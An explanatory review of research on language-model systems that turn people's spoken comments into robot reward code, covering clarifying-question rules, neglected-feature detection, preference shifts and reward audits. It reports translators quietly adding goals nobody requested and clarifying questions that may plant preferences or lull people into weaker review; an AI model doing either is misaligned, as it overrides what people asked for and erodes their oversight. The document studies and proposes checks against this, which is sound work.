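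Newer models don't reliably fill in what people leave unsaid either. *Look Before You Jump In* (Chang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models controlling a simulated arm, with instructions such as "Close the microwave" when a cat was in the door's path. Harm was most frequent when only the image showed the danger, and in about half of the harmful runs the model never mentioned the victim or the hazard. Yet when the researchers just asked whether an instruction was risky, ten of the twelve models recognised the danger in more than 87% of cases.

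That study concerns controlling a robot, not learning a reward, but the same gap could well affect masks. A model asked to list what "Close the microwave" makes relevant might leave out the cat, even though it would name the cat if asked what could go wrong. Asking both questions and keeping every feature named in either answer would take little extra work. The mask should also leave unchanged any norms in the base reward, such as keeping a full mug upright. The learner could then drop a feature such as the bowl when someone dismisses it, without treating every feature they didn't mention as unimportant.

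## When should the robot ask instead of guess?

Some comments stay ambiguous however carefully the translator reads them. "Let's slow it down" could be about the ball or the arm, and if both moved fast in the video, the context doesn't settle it. Masked IRL's clarification step can't help without a demonstration. That leaves the translator with four options:

- Act on the most likely reading. This takes none of the person's time now, but a wrong guess uses up a training run and their next comment.
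- Implement only the clear part, as ROSETTA does when part of a request is impossible. That doesn't help here, because "slow it down" has only one part.
- Train several versions and let the person pick.
- Ask.

### A rule with numbers

Suppose the most likely reading is right with probability $p$, acting on a wrong reading costs $L$, and a question costs $c$. If the answer always settles the matter, the translator should ask when

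$$(1-p)\,L > c.$$

Suppose the penalty is 10 for a wrong reading and 1 for asking a question. At 70% confidence, the translator's expected penalty for guessing is 3, so it should ask. At 95%, the expected penalty is 0.5, so it should guess.

Answers can also be useless or wrong. Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, allow for this in a rule for robots that have just failed at a task and don't know why. Rearranged slightly, their rule is to ask when

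$$(1-v)(1-p)\,L > c + wL,$$

where $v$ is the chance of an unhelpful answer and $w$ the chance of a wrong one. They set $L = 10$, $c = 3$, $v = 0.15$ and $w = 0.05$, so the robot should ask if its diagnosis is right less than 59% of the time. A robot that is right 40% of the time expects a total cost of 7.0 if it acts and 5.4 if it asks. (Both totals include 1 for the repair itself.) At 80%, acting costs 3.0 and asking 4.8. If a question costs only 1, the threshold rises to 82%, and if it costs 10, the robot should never ask.

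For comments on simulated training runs, asking a question usually takes much less time than recovering from a mistake. A wrong guess in the ROSETTA experiments wasted up to a day, while "Do you mean the ball or the arm?" takes seconds to answer if the person is still there. By this rule, the translator should ask here whenever it has serious doubts.

*CATWAY* (2026) penalizes a robot more for some mistakes than for others: 5 for executing an ambiguous instruction, 20 for executing an unsafe one, and 1 for asking about a perfectly clear one. With these penalties, asking is better than executing once an otherwise clear instruction has more than a one-in-six chance of being ambiguous, or more than about a 5% chance of being unsafe. *MIGU* (2026) uses a shortcut that drops the least likely readings as long as the rest cover at least 90% of the probability. This shortcut calls for caution, because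 an unlikely reading may be the one that makes guessing risky.

A question is also pointless if every answer would lead to equally good behaviour. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the assistant asks only if the expected value of asking, minus a penalty for asking, exceeds the value of acting immediately. In the banana example, if the person only wanted the banana off the first shelf, asking which of the three remaining shelves to use would remove a lot of uncertainty without improving the robot's behaviour.

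### Confidence is a poor guide

The translator's own confidence is the obvious source for $p$, but it may be unreliable. Pathak and Krishna tested six fairly small open models that diagnosed failures from images, and found that the models' confidence scores had no relation to whether their diagnoses were right. One model gave a score of 50 out of 100 for every failed grasp. Another gave 100 every time, even when its output was that the cause couldn't be determined.

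The models also ignored the cost of a question. Three of them always or nearly always asked, whether a question cost 1 or 10, and a fourth asked less than 30% of the time even at a cost of 1. The researchers analysed the wording of two models' questions and found that neither model ever asked an open question about what went wrong. Most of their questions sought to confirm a suspected cause.

Even so, a single answer raised the accuracy of four models from 40% or less to 70–81%. But the answers came from a script that used the same words as the models' list of possible causes. When the researchers switched to more natural phrasing, such as "it kept sliding right out of the fingers", accuracy fell to about 50% for two of the four models.

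Larger models may well do better. For now, Pathak and Krishna recommend basing the decision on measured accuracy, which seems right for comments too. A designer could record how often the translator read similar comments correctly and use that rate as $p$.

### Finding what the person never covered

Sometimes the robot needs to ask about something nobody mentioned. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, look for such gaps in demonstrations. For example, a person might guide a robot arm several times as it carries a cup of coffee. The cup is upright every time, but its distance from a nearby laptop varies a lot. The person may not care about the laptop, or may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

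Their method, ASQ (Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying), works as follows:

1. For each feature $i$, it computes the variance $\sigma_i^2$ across the demonstrations.
2. It compares each variance with what simulated demonstrators produce when they attend to that feature and when they ignore it. This is necessary because some features vary more than others anyway.
3. It finds the set $U$ of neglected features that best explains all the variances:

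$$P(U \mid \sigma_1^2,\dots,\sigma_k^2) \;\propto\; P(U)\prod_{i=1}^{k} P(\sigma_i^2 \mid i \text{ neglected or not, according to } U)$$

4. It tells the person, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and requests new demonstrations.
5. It learns the weights from all the demonstrations, treating the new ones mainly as evidence about the named features and the old ones as evidence about the rest.

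A language model supplies $P(U)$ by ruling out features that probably don't matter, such as the distance to a fork. The robot then asks fewer questions, but it will never ask about an unusual preference that involves a feature the model ruled out.

In simulation, the demonstrator neglected one or two of four features in the first ten demonstrations. ASQ generally recovered the true reward with fewer extra demonstrations than asking about random features, and it came close to a version that was given the neglected features.

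Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Before they gave new demonstrations, the robot either offered no guidance, showed its current behaviour, or named the neglected feature. Naming the feature improved the learned reward by 0.021, on a scale where 1 is the gap between the worst and best trajectories. The other two conditions made it worse, by 0.018 and 0.016.

The improvement depended on step 5. With equal weight on all the demonstrations, naming the feature also made the reward worse, by 0.017. So the main benefit of the question may have been that the robot knew what the answer was about. (The researchers always had the robot name the right feature, so this study doesn't test the detection step.)

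The wording also caused trouble. Some participants took the laptop sentence as a request to show a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The robot would do better to ask about what is unclear, for example whether distance matters at all and, if so, how much is enough. The researchers propose first asking whether a feature matters.

### Letting the person compare

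Asking for more demonstrations puts the work back on someone who has already struggled to show what they want. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026), the robot instead shows the person two trajectories that differ in the neglected feature and lets them pick one.

The robot keeps its beliefs about the weights of well-demonstrated features, discards what it inferred about neglected ones, and assumes that irrelevant ones have weights near zero. It then asks about the pair of trajectories whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. Since most of the remaining uncertainty is about the neglected features, the questions concern those. The standard method keeps everything inferred from the demonstrations, so its first questions go toward correcting mistakes. In simulation, the targeted method scored 13% higher after five questions and 11% higher after ten.

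In a study with 12 people, targeting the comparisons and naming the feature each improved the reward, and the combination worked best. Naming the feature also made the choices easier. In simulations where only one feature was missing, though, the reward with naming improved at first and then declined as more answers came in. If people judge only the distance to the laptop, their answers don't show how much that distance matters compared with keeping the cup upright. One participant was similarly unsure how much to prioritise the named feature over the others.

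Comparisons seem well suited to finding the numbers that comments leave out. For example, after saying "way too fast", the person could watch two videos of the robot moving more slowly and say which they prefer.

### When the goal itself is in doubt

ASQ and its successor need a list of features. Comments often change the task, and a request can also rest on a mistaken belief. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) gives the example of someone who asks a chatbot to pay the rent, expecting it to schedule a credit card payment for the end of the month. The chatbot pays at once from the current account and triggers overdraft fees.

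They tested language models on 500 planning problems with this structure. Each model saw the plan the person had in mind, which relied on false beliefs about the starting situation, and only some of the person's goals. It had to name all of them. None of the four models asked a question unprompted. (That is unsurprising, since the prompts requested a final answer.) The researchers then told three of the models to write questions, and another language model, which knew the true goals, answered them. For the two models with results on all five types of problem, the averages were:

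| Model | All goals correct, no questions | All goals correct, after questions | Answers with invented goals, no questions | Answers with invented goals, after questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 18% | 24% | 17% | 33% |
| Qwen | 29% | 24% | 11% | 36% |

Asking questions helped one model and hurt the other, and both invented goals far more often after asking. One likely reason is that the answers often mixed correct information with false or irrelevant remarks. People also ramble, so their answers need to be translated as carefully as their original comments. A translator that treats every remark in an answer as a new requirement could add more unstated goals than if it had guessed.

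### Can a question plant a preference?

Suppose the robot asks, "Should I keep the ball away from the edge?" Someone who has never thought about it may well say yes. The reward then contains a goal the person didn't have before the robot asked, and that goal is recorded as one they approved.

The closest evidence comes from *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment* (Blair, Larson and Law, 2024). In its main study, 21 people taught a system what "respectful" behaviour means for an agent that picks apples among its neighbours' orchards. Participants watched a few varied runs and explained their judgements. GPT-4 Turbo guessed which criteria they were using and suggested others, such as whether the agent helps to pick up garbage. Participants could then revise their explanations, and the system asked about the run it was least sure of.

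The resulting reward models predicted people's later judgements with 68% balanced accuracy, compared with 59% for models built only from the initial explanations. Participants used 12 different criteria for respect in total, and only one pair used the same set. A translator that assumed a typical person's criteria instead of asking would have been wrong in some way about nearly everyone.

But seven of the 21 reassessed the runs after hearing the suggestions, and several said in interviews that the suggestions had changed their definition of respect. Blair and colleagues regard this as useful reflection, but the system could also have led people to adopt its own criteria. The accuracy figures can't rule this out, because people made the test judgements after the dialogue. If they had adopted a criterion from the system, they would have applied it in the test, making the system look more accurate.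 In a smaller study on dilemmas for self-driving cars, accuracy rose from 53% to 65% although only one of nine people went back to revise, so the dialogue probably also helps people express views they already hold.

None of the other studies of questions described so far measured whether a question can suggest its own answer. Merker and colleagues told participants which preferences to teach in both of their studies, and Sikes and Sreedharan used a language model in place of a person. However, *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025) showed that changing only the wording of a question can shift which of two runs people say they prefer, even when the underlying reward stays the same. The effect was significant only in some settings.

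A direct test would ask half the participants about the table's edge, then have everyone choose between videos that differ only in distance from the edge. Until someone runs this test, open questions such as "What bothered you about the speed?" seem safer than suggestions. The prompt in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) calls for a closed list of options, which is reasonable when the options come from the person's words, as with the ball and the arm. The list should still let the person answer "neither" or "I don't mind".

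Clarifying questions can also make people review the results less carefully. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied 180 people using a chat assistant for decisions such as choosing a smart lock. Those who first answered two clarifying questions spent 55 seconds reviewing each response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They also accepted 52% of the responses that broke one of their stated requirements, compared with 39% for the others, and were especially likely to accept errors in the parts they had been asked about. Someone who has just answered a question about the ball's speed might watch the next video less critically and miss a goal the translator added.

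### How much asking costs people

The studies measured effort, but only over short sessions. Naming a feature in ASQ didn't significantly change the workload people reported. In the comparison study, naming a feature lowered workload from about 25 to 17 on a scale of 100. Comparisons were much less physically demanding than new demonstrations (4 against 32), although the two figures come from different groups and overall workload didn't differ significantly. The dialogue about respect took 16 minutes on average and 31 for the slowest person, which is a long time for one value in a toy environment.

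None of these studies measured how tired people get of questions over days or weeks. Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026), in *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, point out that hard-to-answer questions can produce wrong or uncertain replies, which lead to more questions. Their robot therefore chooses questions based on how easy they are to answer as well as how much they would reveal. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2025) addresses repetition by setting $c$ high immediately after a question and lowering it over time. Both ideas are sensible, but a designer still has to guess the parameter values.

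### Showing instead of asking

A person can pick a favourite from ROSETTA's three trained versions without writing anything, and their choice can reveal a priority their comment left out, such as pushing the ball instead of lifting it.

However, people can only choose among behaviours the translator generated. The three versions all come from a single rewritten comment, so if that rewrite gets the person's meaning wrong, all three videos are likely to share the mistake. The videos would be more useful if the translator based them on different readings of the comment, such as one that slows the ball and another that slows the arm.

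People can also misjudge what a video shows. In the ASQ study, participants who watched the robot's current behaviour often misidentified the feature it had trouble with. Still, five of the twelve participants preferred this condition, while five preferred hearing the feature named.

Showing the person videos of several readings takes a training run for each, while asking in words takes none, so asking is better when the readings are easy to name. Videos are better for differences that people recognise but can't describe, such as how slow is slow enough. In either case, the person should be able to reply in their own words, because the right reading may be one the translator didn't consider.

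## How can one check that the reward says what the person said?

The translator writes the reward code after the conversation ends, so the code can include a goal the person never stated, even if they answered every question clearly. Someone therefore has to compare the code with the person's comment.

That comparison is still necessary when the success rate is high, because the translator also writes the success condition and may write the wrong one. Srivastava and colleagues call this error a "semantic hallucination".

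A low success rate can also be misleading. In the ROSETTA experiments, only 66% of the policies people chose had the highest success rate available, and 27%, including the feeble push towards the bin, succeeded less than half the time.

### Three separate measures

Srivastava and colleagues therefore use three measures:

| Measure | Who judges | What they judge | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
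| Satisfaction | The person who made the comment | The new video, compared with the previous one | Goals that don't show in the video |
| Semantic match | Robotics experts | The text of the reward and of the steps that led to it | Effects that appear only in training |
| Success rate | Software | How often the robot meets the generated success condition | Whether the condition is the right one |

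*Semantic match* is how closely the written reward agrees with the comment, whether or not the robot can learn from that reward. It is the only one of the three that is based on the reward itself.

Because the satisfaction score measures improvement over the previous video, a robot that goes from terrible to mediocre can score well. The form also asks how satisfied people are with the task overall, but the published score doesn't use that answer.

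### What the experts look for

Each expert watches a video for context and then reads four texts: the original comment, the grounded comment, the plan and the code. The expert rates from 1 to 7 how well each text after the first matches the one before it, which helps locate mistakes. If the grounded comment wrongly puts the soup can in the drawer, the grounding rating should fall but the plan and code ratings should not, because the plan can still match the grounded comment and the code can still match the plan.

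The form also has yes-or-no questions about whether the plan has missing steps, unnecessary steps or a bad overall strategy, and whether the code leaves out any part of the plan or contains errors of logic or common sense. At the end, experts say whether they would have interpreted the comment in a similar way.

The question about unnecessary steps is best suited to finding unstated goals, but it covers only the plan. The questions about the code cover omissions but not additions, so if the coding model added its own energy penalty, an expert could report it only by lowering the general rating. The instructions also suggest reading mainly the reward function and consulting the success condition as needed, although a wrong goal is often in the success condition.

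The four texts don't include the task sentence. This matters for the ball-spinning series, where the cancelled goal came back through the task sentence while the grounded comment stayed faithful. To catch this, an expert would have had to spot the goal in the plan and mark it as unnecessary. Adding the task sentence to the form, along with a question about unrequested terms in the code, would fix both problems.

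### Reading the scores

The experts' average ratings, rescaled to percentages, were:

| Type of control | Comments | Grounding | Plan | Code | Product of the three averages | Published combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moment by moment | 80 | 95.7 | 87.3 | 84.6 | 70.7 | 78.1 |
| Ready-made movements | 36 | 80.0 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 59.7 | 78.6 |

Srivastava and colleagues describe the combined score as the product of the three ratings, but it is well above the product of their averages for two reasons.

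The first is that they multiply the ratings for each comment and then average the products, which gives a higher figure than multiplying the average ratings when good ratings tend to occur together. Suppose one comment gets 100% for all three steps and another gets 60% for all three. Each step averages 80%, and multiplying those averages gives 51%. Multiplying each comment's ratings first gives 100% and 21.6%, which average 61%.

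The second is that the combined score leaves out comments that the experts found difficult to interpret, which probably explains much of the larger gap in the second row. A product of percentages can't exceed any of its factors, so if all 36 comments had counted, the combined score could not have been above 80.0. Even a score of 78.6 would have required nearly all the faults in the plans and code to fall on comments that the system had already grounded badly.

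Excluding unintelligible comments is defensible, since nobody can say whether a reward matches them. But a translator has to guess most when comments are hard to read, so the headline 78% semantic match probably overstates how well the system avoids unstated goals. The 78% is also an average of ratings of how closely each reward matched, not the share of rewards that matched.

The measures can also give conflicting results. The experts rated the grounding much lower for ready-made movements than for moment-by-moment control, although people were happier with the ready-made movements. Satisfaction therefore can't be used as a measure of semantic match. Srivastava and colleagues list their reliance on experts as a key limitation and suggest that automatic measures might be cheaper and more objective.

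### Asking about changes nobody requested

The commenters answered the more direct question mentioned earlier, about changes they "didn't ask for" and whether they liked them. The form gives the example of someone who asks for neater, smoother movement and finds that the robot also becomes noticeably faster. Commenters who reported a change also described it and said whether the robot was already doing it in the previous video, which could help separate new additions from inherited ones.

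The published results contain no tally of these answers, and none of the paper's defined metrics uses them.

### Measuring the distance to a known reward

If somebody had written down the true reward, a computer could compare the generated one with it directly. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) introduced a measure for this called the EPIC distance, which doesn't require training a policy. The calculation has two stages. The first removes any potential-based shaping from each reward $R$:

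$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\big]$$

Here $A$ is a random action, and $S$ and $S'$ are random states. If a translator adds a shaping term based on a potential, every part of that term cancels in this expression. The second stage computes the correlation $\rho$ between the two cleaned-up rewards over many steps, and turns it into a distance:

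$$D = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

The distance is 0 for equivalent rewards and 1 for opposite ones. Suppose the true reward has only a speed term, and the translator adds a term for staying away from the table's edge. If the two terms vary independently after the first stage and the edge term has half the standard deviation of the speed term, $\rho$ is 0.89 and the distance is 0.23. If their standard deviations are equal, the distance is 0.38.

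In the 2020 experiments, the distance from a learned reward to the true one predicted how well policies trained on the learned reward would perform, even in new environments. But the first stage evaluates the reward on random combinations of states, many of which may never occur. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) points out that this means evaluating a learned reward outside its training data, where its values are inaccurate.

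*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) explains that EPIC also ignores changes of scale and added constants. This is usually right, but when a run ends at success, a constant bonus per step can teach the robot to delay finishing, and EPIC would not detect the bonus. *STARC* (2023) provides a general framework for building such distances and compares many variants. It shows that results depend considerably on how one removes shaping, rescales the rewards and measures the remaining difference.

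The bigger obstacle is that there is no record of the true reward of a person who comments on a robot, so these distances are mostly useful in research with simulated people. Corrective comments, which ask for the same task done better, might be an exception. For these, the old reward can serve as the reference, and a large distance between the old and new rewards would be a reason to check whether the goal has changed. It would not be proof, because shaping terms that aren't based on a potential also increase the distance.

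### Testing the reward against a person's ranking

People who can't write down a reward can usually rank a few videos. Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, define a human-aligned reward as one that keeps a given preference ordering over trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduced a score for how nearly a reward does this, the Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which also works when the person ranks only some of the videos. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) gives the formula:

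$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}$$

$P$ is the number of pairs that have the same order in the person's ranking and the reward's, and $Q$ is the number that have opposite orders. $X_0$ is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and $Y_0$ is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from −1 for complete disagreement to 1 for complete agreement.

The three ways to write "slow down" make a good test case. Suppose the person likes speeds of 0.02 and 0.01 equally, likes 0.05 less, and likes a robot that stands still least of all. Comparing this ranking with the total rewards worked out earlier gives:

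| Penalty | $P$ | $Q$ | $X_0$ | $Y_0$ | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap at 0.02 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 100 × speed² | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 6 × speed | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 | −0.77 |

The coefficient correctly gives a low score to the third penalty, which makes standing still the best option. But it scores the squared penalty, which pushes the robot to go as slowly as possible, above the cap. The cap loses points because it ranks standing still above the fast run, a mistake that matters little if training finds the best behaviour. The coefficient weights every pair equally, but training depends mostly on which behaviour ranks highest, so a tester should check which pairs disagree as well as the score.

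A ranking also can't reveal an unstated goal unless the videos differ in the relevant feature. If the ball is equally far from the edge in every video, the edge term has no effect on the order. The tester needs a pair of videos that differ only in distance from the edge. If the person has no preference between them but the reward scores one higher, the person's answer doesn't support the edge term.

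Such pairs don't have to be real videos. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill (2026), in *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling*, describe imagined runs by their feature totals alone and compare pairs that differ in at most two features. Shi and Knox also use invented runs, and choose each pair so that the answer eliminates about half of the remaining possible weights. If the person prefers run A to run B, the weights $w$ must satisfy

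$$w^\top(x_A - x_B) \ge 0,$$

where $x_A$ and $x_B$ list the feature totals. A generated reward that breaks this inequality contradicts the person. Neither paper tested the idea on real people. Shi and Knox offer only theory, and Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues took their answers from a known reward or a language model. People may find it hard to judge a list of totals, especially for something like smoothness.

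Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also found that longer instructions are a poor substitute for checking. They had a language model write rewards for setting pandemic rules, dosing insulin and driving on a highway, then compared how each reward ranked 500 runs with how the true reward ranked them. Even an extremely detailed description of the true reward often produced no better alignment than no description.

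### Writing the reward as readable rules

Checking is easier if the translator writes rules that people can read. Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues (2026), in *From LLM-Generated Specifications to Learned Quadruped Locomotion*, had language models write rewards for a four-legged robot in *signal temporal logic*, a formal language for stating what must hold over a stretch of time. In this notation, "way too fast" could become

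$$\mathbf{G}_{W}\,(\text{speed} \le v_{\max}),$$

which means that the speed stays at or below $v_{\max}$ throughout the time window $W$. Software turns the rule into a number by taking the smallest margin in the window. With a limit of 0.02 and speeds of 0.015, 0.018 and 0.03, the result is −0.01, so the robot broke the rule by 0.01. The training reward combines these margins, and a reviewer can see how well the robot satisfies each rule.

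The language models supplied only the form of the rules. Atasever and colleagues set the numbers in the rules from 50 runs by expert policies in each speed range, and discarded any rule that those policies broke more than half the time.

That filter removes unrealistic rules, but it compares them with the experts' behaviour, not the user's words. If the experts happen to keep their bodies low, a rule requiring a low body passes even if nobody wanted it. If the user asks for a movement the experts never make, the filter might reject a rule that matches the request.

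Reading the rules also doesn't show what is missing from them. When the researchers left the choice of gait open, one policy matched the commanded speed in every test, but it used a bounding gait even at 0.3 metres per second. Its legs moved rapidly while its body bobbed up and down, which the researchers call visibly unnatural. In a case like this, every rule could be faithful to the request and still allow unnatural movement, because the request omitted something people care about.

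### Having a model watch the video

Several recent systems use a model that takes video as input to judge a robot's behavior. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) uses one to find faults in the robot's movement while a language model revises the reward. Three other video models then score the final policies. These three models receive the task description, videos from three angles and some facts from the simulator, but not the reward code.

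The judges always score the same two things from 1 to 5: posture and style, and limb coordination. Those criteria suit a request for a trot, but the judges also apply them to "Run forward as fast as possible", which doesn't mention style. On that task, the fastest simulated runner scored 7.08 for speed and staying upright, and the judges gave it 4.11. Another runner scored only 3.42 but got 4.33 from the judges. A designer who selected rewards by the judges' scores would add a preference for style that the user never stated.

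The judges can also fail to notice when a policy doesn't do what the user stated. One policy that was supposed to trot got 3.94 out of 5 from them, although its accuracy in the simulator was 0.0%. That measure multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness, so failing at any one of them can make it zero. Sadikoglu and colleagues accept that the judges' scores alone can't establish correct coordination, and read them alongside simulator measurements and human preferences.

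ROOT first expands the request into a longer specification that includes likely failures. During the search, the video model compares the robot's behaviour with this specification, so any assumption made in the expansion counts as part of the request, much like a guess in ROSETTA's grounded comment.

Video judges are still useful for finding faults. In a version of ROOT with no record of earlier attempts, removing the video feedback reduced average accuracy from 10.7% to 1.9%. To check faithfulness to the comment, though, a judge should have a scoring sheet with one item for each thing the person said and a question about what else changed.

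### A term-by-term audit

The checks so far suggest a simple audit that someone could do before training. It is a synthesis, not a tested method.

1. Compare the new reward with the old one line by line. List everything the translator added, changed or removed, including weights and the success condition.
2. Give each item a source: words in the original comment, something specific in the context, the old task, or a learning need. Use the person's own words, because a rewritten comment may already contain a guess.
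3. Trace the direction, the numbers and the shape of each term separately. In the walking reward from *Residual Reward Models*, for example, the request gives some support for penalising a crouch but none for penalising a robot that stands taller than 1.2 metres.
4. Check that the code measures what its label claims. *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026) warns that reward code can be precise and still miss the intended behaviour when the available variables don't capture what matters.
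5. Accept "learning need" as a source only if the term is based on a potential, or if someone can explain why it won't change the best behaviour.
6. Go through the comment phrase by phrase and look for anything the reward leaves out.
7. Flag everything without a source, and remove it or ask the person about it.

Suppose the person has watched the ball task and says, "Way too fast. Let's slow it down." The translator returns this reward, in which the ball's speed limit follows ROSETTA's code and the other additions are invented for illustration:

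```python
rew = old_reward
rew -= 0.5 * (ball_speed > 0.02)
rew -= 0.5 * (arm_speed > 0.1)
rew += 0.2 * edge_distance
rew -= 0.01 * energy_used
```

The audit would give:

| Part | Source | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Old reward | The old task | Keep it, since nobody cancelled the task |
| Penalty for a fast ball | "Way too fast", "slow it down" | Keep it if "it" means the ball |
| Limit of 0.02 | None | Flag it: at this speed the ball can't reach the target in time |
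| Weight of 0.5 | None | Flag it: it is negligible next to 30 points per step at the target |
| Penalty for a fast arm | "It", if the arm also moved fast in the video | Ask whether the person meant the ball, the arm or both |
| Reward for distance from the edge | None | Remove it |
| Energy penalty | Possibly a learning need | Remove it unless someone can justify it |

The translator had to choose a speed limit, but the person should see the number or compare videos at a few speeds the robot can achieve in time. If the arm penalty stays, the person should check its limit and weight the same way.

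The audit depends on judgement, and "context" is the easiest label to misuse, because a reviewer can justify almost any guess as something the person had in mind. Requiring the reviewer to cite a moment in the video or an earlier comment would help. A language model could do a first pass, but if it also wrote the reward, it may fail to flag its own assumptions.

Reading terms one at a time also misses problems that appear only when the terms are added together, as in the walking reward that gave half its maximum for standing still. The reviewer should also calculate the total reward for a few simple behaviours, such as standing still, repeating the old behaviour and doing what the person asked.

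Researchers could test the audit by adding unstated goals to otherwise faithful rewards, then counting how many of those goals reviewers catch and how many legitimate terms they flag by mistake.
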